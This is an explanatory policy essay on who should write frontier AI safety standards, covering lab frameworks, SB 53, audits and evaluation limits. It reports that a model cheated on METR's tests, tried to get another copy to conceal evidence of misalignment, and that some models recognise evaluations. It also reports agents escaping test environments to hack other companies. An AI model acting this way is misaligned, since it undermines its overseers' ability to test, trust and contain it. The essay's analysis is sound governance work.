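# Who should write AI safety standards, and whether the leading labs' own standards can become one

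## What a safety standard is and who writes the rules for frontier AI now

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and mostly decide for themselves how much danger is too much. Each has a safety framework, its own written rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. A food or aircraft maker, by contrast, follows safety rules that many parties accept and that it did not write alone. Labs, researchers and legislators now disagree about whether frontier AI can get such rules and who should write them.

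### What counts as a standard

A safety standard is a statement, accepted by others besides its author, of what counts as safe enough or as adequate practice. This is close to the definition in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who wants the statement to be detailed, mutually agreed and updated by experts over time. Agreement matters more than detail, so a framework that only OpenAI has adopted is not a standard, however careful it is. It would become one if rivals, outside checkers or a regulator began to hold labs to it.

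Standards professionals use the word more broadly. The researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing about AI standards when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, cite a US government definition that includes terminology, the dimensions of parts and test methods. They note that perhaps most such standards exist to make products work together or to save buyers research, and have little to do with safety. Brundage also distinguishes his sense from a "technical standard", a text that a standards organisation has formally adopted. Some things are too hard to state precisely, so people can agree on what is safe enough without such a text. A technical standard can also be behind a paywall and have few readers.

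Unlike a standard, a law binds firms whether or not they accept it. Many safety laws refer to a standard instead of containing one. A best practice is looser than a standard. It is a way of working that experienced people consider the best available, and it need not be written down precisely. An evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. If a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in three runs out of ten, the lab still needs a standard to know whether three is too many.

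An outcome standard sets the result a firm must reach, while a process standard sets the steps it must take. A limit on contaminants in food is an outcome standard, since producers can choose how to keep the food clean. Rules that list the tests an aircraft manufacturer must carry out are a process standard. An outcome standard needs a result that somebody can measure. A process standard can be used without one, but a firm may then complete every step and still build something unsafe. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this problem for AI. They proposed that standards require organisations to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems, and forbid them to conclude that a system is safe merely because they have finished a checklist.

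### How practice usually becomes law

In the United States the road from habit to legal duty tends to run the same way in one technology after another. O’Keefe and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Safety experts in an industry, who know each other informally, develop and settle on good ways of working.
2. A private standards organisation turns some of these into a formal text. Its procedure is open to all interested parties, balances them against one another and allows appeals.
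3. Legislators or regulators who want a rule on the subject point to that text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference.
4. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) try to bring the texts of different countries into line.

Federal policy favours this route. *Circular A-119*, guidance to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), discourages them from relying on standards that only the government uses. OMB notes that Congress had already put that policy into law in a 1995 act on technology transfer. Agencies can still write their own standards. The European Union often works in the opposite order, passing a law in general terms and then having standards organisations fill in the detail.

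O'Keefe and colleagues describe the American pattern without endorsing it, and they list many drawbacks. Industry employees fill many of the seats in standards organisations, which raises the risk of capture, where a rule-writer or auditor serves the firms it is meant to check. The process is slow, though faster than most government rule-making. It also encourages uniformity over experiment and gives the public little say. One advantage is that American law gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection, so competitors can work together on safety with less legal risk. In a reply beneath the essay, a researcher who had earlier argued for AI standards wrote that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading firms to everyone else and have trouble changing what the leaders do, a limit that bears directly on frontier labs.

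Frontier AI has so far skipped a step on this path, because the labs' practice reached legislators before any standards organisation had turned it into an agreed text. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish theirs, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), these frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws could require a lab to have rules, but there was no accepted document they could cite for what the rules should contain.

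Such a document, if it existed, would be a canonical standard, meaning the one that labs, auditors, courts and governments all treat as the reference. A standard can be widely accepted without being canonical, for instance when two industry bodies publish rival texts and each has its followers. If a standard is canonical, a lab that passes an audit knows that a court will judge it by the same text. Brundage hopes for some convergence, where separately written standards come to require the same things, but also for some divergence, so that one text can set a minimum while others push firms to keep improving.

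### What a lab-written rule looks like

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two danger levels for each, High and Critical. Its rule for the High level in cybersecurity has four parts.

OpenAI defines the danger level by what a model can do. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. OpenAI runs evaluations meant to indicate when a model may have reached that level. For a model that has, OpenAI requires strong security around the model, protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and, before large-scale use inside the company, protection against misalignment, meaning a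 model that pursues aims its makers did not intend. An internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Most of this is a process standard. The only outcome it requires is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI quantifies severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but doesn't specify numerically how much risk reduction is sufficient. Under the framework, someone at OpenAI makes that judgment.

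At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also defines. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached Critical already. OpenAI first assigned that level on 1 September, to a different model, Astra, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The experts may have been wrong about the July model, but OpenAI was the only party they could put the question to.

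OpenAI can also change the text, and said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The danger levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI released a model for finding security flaws to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Labs normally revise their rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) had gone through eight versions by May 2026, four of them since February, and the latest revised the danger level for novel chemical and biological weapons. Frequent changes may well be improvements, given how fast the models change, but they also mean that a lab can redefine a danger level while its model is approaching it.

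### California's SB 53

Writing such a framework was only a custom until September 2025, when California's SB 53 made it a legal duty for some developers. The law applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

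The law lists ten topics that the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased models and the risks from a lab's internal use of its own models. The lab must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law leaves the substance to the lab and does not fix a danger level or prescribe a test. The first topic is how the lab incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so the legislature left room for an accepted standard if one appears.

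The duties around the framework are firmer. A lab that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Breaking its own framework also counts as a violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

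A lab can also choose which of its documents the law applies to. OpenAI has written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and declares it to be its framework under the California act. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. The two overlap heavily, and the middle cyber tier in the legal document repeats the Preparedness Framework's High level almost word for word. But the legal document uses the statute's definition of a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high and requires approval for continued development. Its flat promise to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness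 Framework. Under OpenAI's own division of the two documents, a penalty for breaching the legal framework would probably not cover that promise.

### Four jobs

People who argue over who should regulate AI are often arguing about different tasks. Someone has to write the standard, someone has to check whether labs comply, and someone has to punish breaches. Someone may also have to license the checkers, which means deciding who is competent and independent enough for a clean report on a lab to be credible. One institution can do all of this, but the tasks can also be divided among several.

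Under SB 53, the labs write their own safety rules and the Attorney General punishes violations. Checking whether a lab follows its rules is mostly left to the lab. Labs must disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to hire an auditor, an outside body that checks a lab's claims and practices against a standard and has access to non-public information. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, though the auditor would still have measured each lab against the lab's own rules. Because the law requires no audits, the state has no auditors to license.

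Some labs have begun to let in outside reviewers anyway. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring under protocols that include a secure on-site environment and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Anthropic has taken a small step towards licensing reviewers. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to approve the outside reviewers Anthropic selects. The Trust is still part of Anthropic's structure, and its power doesn't extend to who may review other companies.

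Brundage divides the field somewhat differently, into standards, incentives and evidence. Labs need to know what counts as safe enough, they need a reason to comply, and everyone else needs grounds for believing that they do. Writing the rules falls under standards, and checking compliance falls under evidence. Incentives include punishments such as fines, but also insurance premiums, investors' demands and the conditions that governments and companies set when they buy AI systems. Evidence includes what labs publish and what whistleblowers report, as well as outside assessment. Licensing has no separate category, though it determines how much an outside assessment is worth as evidence. Different bodies can write the rules and punish violations. Brundage wants Congress to fine labs that violate a specific set of standards, but he thinks it may be good for the standards themselves to evolve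 through an industry body or a market of private regulators.

The main positions differ most over who should write the standards. Some would leave this to the labs for now and rely on auditors, who see inside several companies, to spread the practices that work until the labs' frameworks converge. Others want a self-regulatory organisation, a body that the industry funds and that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. A proposal that allows more competition would have government set public goals and license rival private bodies, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), to work out how to meet them and to assess developers or their systems. Still others want a public agency to write the standards itself.

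## Why no one can yet say what good safety practice is

A safety standard for frontier AI has to specify which tests a lab must run, which safeguards it must have and how much risk may remain afterwards. Nobody can yet specify any of these with much confidence. A test may not measure the danger it is meant to measure. A safeguard that worked in a lab's trial may fail once real users, or the model itself, start working around it. Research can improve tests and safeguards, but it can't settle how much risk to accept, because that is a question of values on which people who agree on all the facts can still disagree.

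A lab's decision to release a model usually combines measurements, predictions and value judgments in one verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement, and said it had added safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The danger levels rest on measurements. The claim about safeguards is a prediction of what will happen outside the lab, and "sufficiently" is a value judgment. An outsider who objects to the release has to work out which of these to dispute.

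### Whether tests measure the danger

Evaluators openly say their tests are weak. Alex Mallen, who studies loss of human control over AI at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher on AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results vary for more reasons when a test covers a whole system instead of the bare model, or several agents working together.

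In biology, a high test score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments. According to Inside Privacy, it also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because making a weapon involves practical barriers. A test of a model's answers can't measure how often those barriers would stop someone.

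Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the same review. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and more tests of the same kind will repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

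Some of the ignorance comes from a lack of testing time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, one fewer than it had agreed with OpenAI, and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. More time would fix this part of the problem, but it wouldn't help with a model that recognises the test.

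Evaluations are still worth having. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluator, considers them among the best evidence the industry has about its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. So a standard can reasonably require labs to run evaluations, but it is much harder to specify what a lab must do when a score reaches a certain value.

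### One model, three scores

METR (2026) ran into this difficulty in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

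To get the figure, METR gives a model many software tasks of known human length and fits a curve through its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of h depends heavily on the few longest tasks, because the model succeeds at most of the short ones and they provide little information about where it starts to fail.

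Sol cheated on some of the long tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It had to decide how to score the runs in which Sol cheated.

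Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for every model with a time horizon above 24 hours. No lab or government has adopted this rule. The table shows how it would apply to Sol under each scoring method.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Extra safeguards under the invented rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
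| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly at the level of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. It compares the test to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

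The rule looks objective because it contains a number, yet the choice of scoring decides whether Sol falls under it. A drafter could write the scoring method into the standard, which would end the argument over Sol without making the rule a good one. If cheating counts as failure, every detected cheat lowers the score, so a model that cheats a lot may escape safeguards that an honest model of the same ability would need. If cheating counts as success, a model gets credit for weeks of engineering when all it did was find the answer. (Finding the answer takes skill too, of a kind that matters for hacking, but the rule was supposed to measure something else.)

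Even if the scoring were settled, statistical uncertainty would remain. The intervals for the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates both contain 24 hours. A cautious drafter might apply the rule whenever the top of the interval exceeds the limit, which would cover Sol under either estimate. That approach would also cover weaker models that evaluators had measured imprecisely, and whether this is acceptable for the sake of caution is not a question about measurement.

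METR instead judged Sol from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but it is a judgment by experienced people, and a standard that other auditors could apply would have to spell out how to reach it.

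### Whether safeguards work outside the test

Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what the models do, and try to contain them during risky tests. In the summer of 2026, containment failed at more than one lab. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, one of many incidents according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Meta admitted one of its models had broken into another company's system during cybersecurity testing.

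Auditors may be able to learn from such incidents how a safeguard fails, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, they would also need to know how many times a model tried to get out and was stopped, and how many times it got out unnoticed.

Monitoring has the same problem in a worse form. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this reassuring on balance, since a company that catches overt misbehaviour would probably also catch something more serious. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A lab could see few incidents in its monitoring log either because its model behaves well or because its monitoring has stopped working. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release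 cannot rule out the second explanation, because the evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

According to the press release for the International AI Safety Report, many safeguards are improving, but risk management techniques are still "fallible". A standard could therefore require a lab to monitor its models, but it could hardly require the monitoring to catch 99% of sabotage attempts, since nobody knows how many attempts there are.

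### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI's framework and California's SB 53 both set a minimum size for the disasters they cover, though the two thresholds are very different. Neither sets a limit on how likely such a disaster may be. Even a lab with perfect tests and perfectly understood safeguards would need that limit, or some substitute for it.

The risk of biological weapons shows why evidence can't settle what good safety practice is. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant issue. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk, and would adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Someone who fears that the first harmful example could kill a great many people would adjust it sooner. Both could accept the same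 test results and still disagree, because they give different weights to a harm that may never come and to slower progress in medicine.

Standards bodies have little practice at deciding value-laden questions. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about one such question, fairness in large language models. Many doubted that technical committees were equipped to handle it. In the United States, under the "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's is a sign of possible discrimination. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard following that rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. ISO and a sister body have published a technical report that avoids dealing directly with fairness by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

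A standards body could take a similar approach to catastrophic risk, requiring labs to document how they decided what was acceptable without telling them what to decide. Countries probably disagree less about mass death than about fair hiring, though they may disagree just as much about what to give up to make mass death less likely.

### The case for having no single standard yet

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies such as ISO should leave the newest problems alone. One reason is that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, far longer than Anthropic now leaves between versions of its framework. Another is that these bodies work by consensus, and there is no consensus on new problems. Interviewees said that newcomers to a committee reopened questions members had nearly settled, so efforts to include more people slowed the process further. ISO has faster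 routes, such as letting an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, but Roberts and Ziosi consider them still too slow for AI, and more open to capture because they involve less scrutiny.

One proposal divides the work between two kinds of institution. Formal bodies would handle the "trailing edge", meaning well-established problems where a general description of good process can stay useful while the technology changes. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, is one example and is among the few international AI standards that companies have begun to use. At the "leading edge", newer and quicker institutions such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write specifications, which are more detailed technical requirements.

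A standard that gives dimensions and performance requirements is enough for building and testing a shipping container. Advanced AI also needs a more detailed specification. The standard might require a lab to evaluate its models, while the specification would name the benchmark to use. An institution that works faster than the standards body could then replace the benchmark when it was no longer useful.

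Roberts and Ziosi want to keep the older standards bodies, although letting the new institutions take over entirely would be simpler. An AI model works without a safety standard, so the pressure to adopt one has to come from outside, and the older bodies already have certification schemes and texts that governments cite. ISO had little success with internet standards against a newer body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, but Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI will follow this precedent, because internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect at all.

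Their evidence comes from fairness, and they do not claim that it generalises to every area. Their argument about speed probably applies more strongly to catastrophic risks, since they chose fairness partly because it is a relatively mature field. A weakness of the division of labour is that some of the quick institutions are consortia that work closely with the labs, so the most consequential details would come from the people nearest to the firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another such body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It is also unclear who would decide when a problem was settled enough to hand over to ISO.

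### How an early standard fixes a mistake in place

After a standard is published, lawmakers cite it in laws, auditors learn to apply it, labs build their testing around it and customers write it into contracts. All of them have a reason to keep it, even those who know it is flawed. Replacing it requires reaching consensus again, while the models keep changing.

Standards bodies wrote many of their existing standards on bias for narrower systems that sort data into groups, such as those that decide which job applicants are worth interviewing. Language models produce text for many purposes, and it is doubtful how far those standards apply to them, so a lab could comply with one and learn little about its own model.

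A safety standard could do more damage than that. Suppose a standard written in the summer of 2026 limited how often evaluators may catch a model cheating. It would have looked sensible after METR's report on Sol. But a lab might find it easiest to comply by penalising the model in training whenever its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, revealed a plan to cheat. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding such training, which would pressure the model to hide its intentions. The standard would reward labs for spoiling one of the better sources of evidence about their models, and every lab that complied this way would make the same mistake at once.

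The lock-in argument is strongest against rules that name a particular test, number or technique. It is much weaker against a duty to publish how an evaluator scored a test, or against AEF-1's 20 business days for evaluators. A lab may object to the delay, but later discoveries seem unlikely to show that evaluators should have had less time.

### Meta's opposition

Zuckerberg's objection is partly about timing, but he also thinks each company should answer for its own products. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Three days later Zuckerberg replied on X that each lab has both the "responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as safe training allows (quoted in Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI*, 2026). He argued that labs that neglect alignment will fall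 behind, and that they face "significant" liability if their models cause harm (Thomas, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, 2026). He offered Meta's own conduct as evidence, since it had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same.

He repeated the point in an interview later that month: "I don’t think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination." He also said there was plenty of commercial incentive to get safety right (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

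These remarks respond to a call for a slowdown, not to a proposal for a common standard, which could let each lab choose its own pace. Evidence of Meta's attitude to shared rules is more scattered. The company refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI in July 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *The EU just issued guidelines for AI safety* (2025). Yildirim relays a report that the Trump administration dropped a possible executive order creating a self-regulatory body after industry leaders, including Zuckerberg, opposed it. In his essay, Zuckerberg rejects a "rigid process and review timeline" for new models and prefers close cooperation between labs and government. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership.

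A fear of concentrated power underlies this. He said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. He argues in the essay that no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone, because people's values conflict. His argument is about AI systems, but it extends fairly naturally to standards. A single standard for acceptable risk would also put some people's values above others', and this objection would apply even if the science were complete.

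Zuckerberg supports some shared measures. He calls the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants a larger and more diverse group of them, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, and he writes in his essay that an "industry-wide version of this process would be helpful". He also wants the labs to coordinate if AI that improves itself shows any sign of harmful behaviour. ETV Bharat describes Meta as opposed to oversight by any private or public entity, which is stronger than what Zuckerberg has written.

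His argument about incentives is partly right. Muse came out late and still became the most downloaded app in both big American app stores, so the delay does not seem to have hurt Meta much. But customers who notice when an assistant mishandles their messages have much less reason to notice when a model breaks into a stranger's system during a test, as Meta's did.

Liability ought to cover such cases, but the damages from a disaster on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes could exceed what any company can pay. And a court deciding whether a lab took reasonable care will look for an account of good practice, which nobody has.

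But Zuckerberg's essay also calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history and says even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A lab that believes this has a strong incentive to favour release when the evidence is doubtful.

### What stays in force in the meantime

Critics of waiting reply that frontier AI already has rules, and that without a common standard each lab's own rules stay in force. This describes the current situation accurately. SB 53 holds a lab to the framework it wrote. Under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which Zuckerberg helped to craft, independent auditors assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to The Tribune's *Trump, tech giants sign self-policing AI pledge*. The lab therefore sets the standard it is judged by in this case too. Private rules can also become hard to change,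 as the labs' early frameworks began to do when legislators built on them.

The labs' safety practice seems poor and uneven, which is one reason to think a common standard would do better today. Fortune (2025) reported on an index that gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ or a C for safety, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got Ds or a D-. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed competition and the lack of binding rules. The grades show that one group of critics finds the labs wanting, but they can't show that an agreed standard would have been any better, because the graders had to rely on their own view of good practice, which is the matter in dispute.

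While nobody knows what works, there is also some value in labs using different methods, because a bad method is then confined to the lab that chose it. *Risk Tiers*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the differences between labs encourage experiments in risk management but make it hard to compare how well the practices work. Outsiders learn very little from these experiments if labs report their results in incompatible ways.

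Whether society should let labs follow different rules depends largely on how far the damage from a failure would spread. If a failure would hurt only a lab's own customers, labs can differ and society can copy the best rules later. But if one lab's failure could start an epidemic, everyone's safety depends largely on the weakest set of rules. The critics' reply is therefore a strong argument for a common minimum against the worst outcomes. It doesn't help in choosing the number in a rule like the invented one for Sol, where a wrong common answer could be worse than several different ones.

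The labs could agree on some things before the science is ready, such as how to report cheating in a test or how long outside evaluators get with a model. AEF-1 already covers the evaluators' time, but it is voluntary, and SecureBio, an outside evaluator, got four days with a model.

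## The case for letting labs write first and auditors bring the standards together

Some people accept that nobody can write a good standard yet but still want audits to begin. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for this in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wants outside auditors to start by checking each lab against the rules it wrote for itself. He thinks that after a few years the auditors may have learned enough for best practices to converge and for somebody to write a canonical standard.

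Ball was about to join OpenAI at the time to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He disclosed this and presents the proposal as his own. A system that starts from the labs' own rules would probably suit his new employer, so the proposal's premises deserve a close look.

### Ball's argument

When Ball wrote, the federal government was deciding case by case which frontier models the public could use. It had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seemed to be going to only a few companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a model released. Officials met the leading AI companies in August to end the confusion, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not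 making its rules public. Ball also doubted that a federal standard would be any good, because the officials were new to the subject and a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

Ball's own proposal starts from the claim that people can learn what good safety practice is only from real-world experience. His example is Fable, which Anthropic released with very tight restrictions on some kinds of request. He thinks the company could have loosened them without making the model less safe once it had watched large numbers of people use it.

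The labs have most of this experience, so Ball thinks they are best placed to write down what they have learned. He treats their published frameworks as a starting point and assumes more detailed and candid versions exist in private. State laws already require labs to publish a framework, and he would like a federal law to do the same.

Ball wants auditors to check whether a lab follows its published framework, because outsiders can't tell. The auditors would also examine how the lab governs the internal use of its strongest models to build the next ones, which outsiders see even less of. He wants them to audit the lab as a whole instead of individual models, partly because labs produce many models and may one day change them daily. Rules about how a lab makes decisions should also stay useful for longer than rules about one model, which makes them better candidates for a shared standard.

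Ball prefers private auditors to government ones. Private auditors can pay technical experts more and buy computing power quickly, and he thinks they are more likely to invent new methods, such as continuous audits that AI systems help carry out. Foreign governments may also trust them more than they would trust an American agency. The government could license these auditors, as he had proposed in 2025.

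Convergence depends on Ball's last step. Technical experts who work inside the labs would learn quickly, and he writes that it is "possible to imagine convergence on best practices within a reasonable time horizon". He is neutral on whether private bodies or a government agency should then write the canonical standard.

The labs clearly know the most about their own models, but a lab that knows which rule is best may still prefer to publish one that is easier to meet. The argument from experience is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Anthropic can quickly learn from millions of users that a restriction blocks harmless questions, but it should not wait for an engineered epidemic to learn that a restriction is too weak.

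### How a rule could travel between labs

Ball doesn't explain in detail how auditors' insights would turn into common rules. The process would probably have to go roughly like this:

1. An auditor works at several labs and sees how each one applies its framework in practice.
2. The auditor notices where the rules differ.
3. While checking compliance, the auditor finds that some rules are too vague to check and that others fail even when staff follow them.
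4. The auditor recommends the better rule to the next client.
5. Once most labs have adopted it, an industry body, a group of auditors or an agency writes it down.

An argument from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, supports the early steps. Apollo wants outsiders to look for scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its developer, while the lab is still training the model. Skill at detecting scheming does little to distinguish one lab's product from another's, so Apollo thinks an outside evaluator could pool this expertise across several companies. It adds that this works only once the practice has become normal, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

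The fourth step is harder, because much of what an auditor learns is confidential. In the summer of 2026 AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a protected computer. The set-up hid the test questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report. The partners published their method, which other evaluators can copy, but they didn't publish a safety score, so others can't learn from the result.

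The lab may also limit what its reviewers examine. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed how the agents had communicated. MINT Research reports that their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers could therefore warn another lab about what such agents do, but had little basis for saying which training practice to avoid.

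An auditor can usually tell a client about another lab's rule, because the labs' frameworks are public. It is much harder to share the evidence that the rule works, and without that evidence the client has little reason to accept a rule that costs it money.

### Three labs and three clauses

Imagine three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that share an auditor who visits each lab once a year. Their frameworks differ in three clauses, which cover how many days outside testers get with the finished model before its release, how soon staff must tell the head of safety about an incident (such as a model breaking out of a test environment), and who may approve a release.

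| Clause (Alder / Birch / Cedar) | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days for testing before release | 30 / 15 / 5 | 15 / 15 / 5 | 15 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| Time to report an incident | "promptly" / 7 days / 24 hours | 7 days / 7 days / 24 hours | 7 days / 24 hours / 24 hours | 24 hours / 24 hours / 24 hours |
| Who approves a release | chief executive / chief executive and head of safety / board committee | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

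The labs' rules for reporting incidents converge on the strictest version. In round 1, the auditor can't tell whether Alder's staff reported "promptly", so Alder adopts Birch's seven-day deadline so that it can pass an audit. In round 2, the auditor finds that Birch's staff reported an incident on day six, within the deadline, but the computer logs that would have explained it were already gone. Cedar's logs had survived a similar incident. Birch switches to a 24-hour deadline, and Alder follows a year later. The stricter rule adds little burden and delays no product, and the auditor can point to a case in which the looser one failed.

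Test timing goes the other way. All three labs keep their promises, so each gets a clean report. Alder's managers notice that their models reach customers 25 days later than they would under Cedar's rule, and ask the auditor what the extra time has achieved, but the auditor doesn't know. Alder cuts its period to 15 days. Birch drops to five to keep up with Cedar, and then Alder does too.

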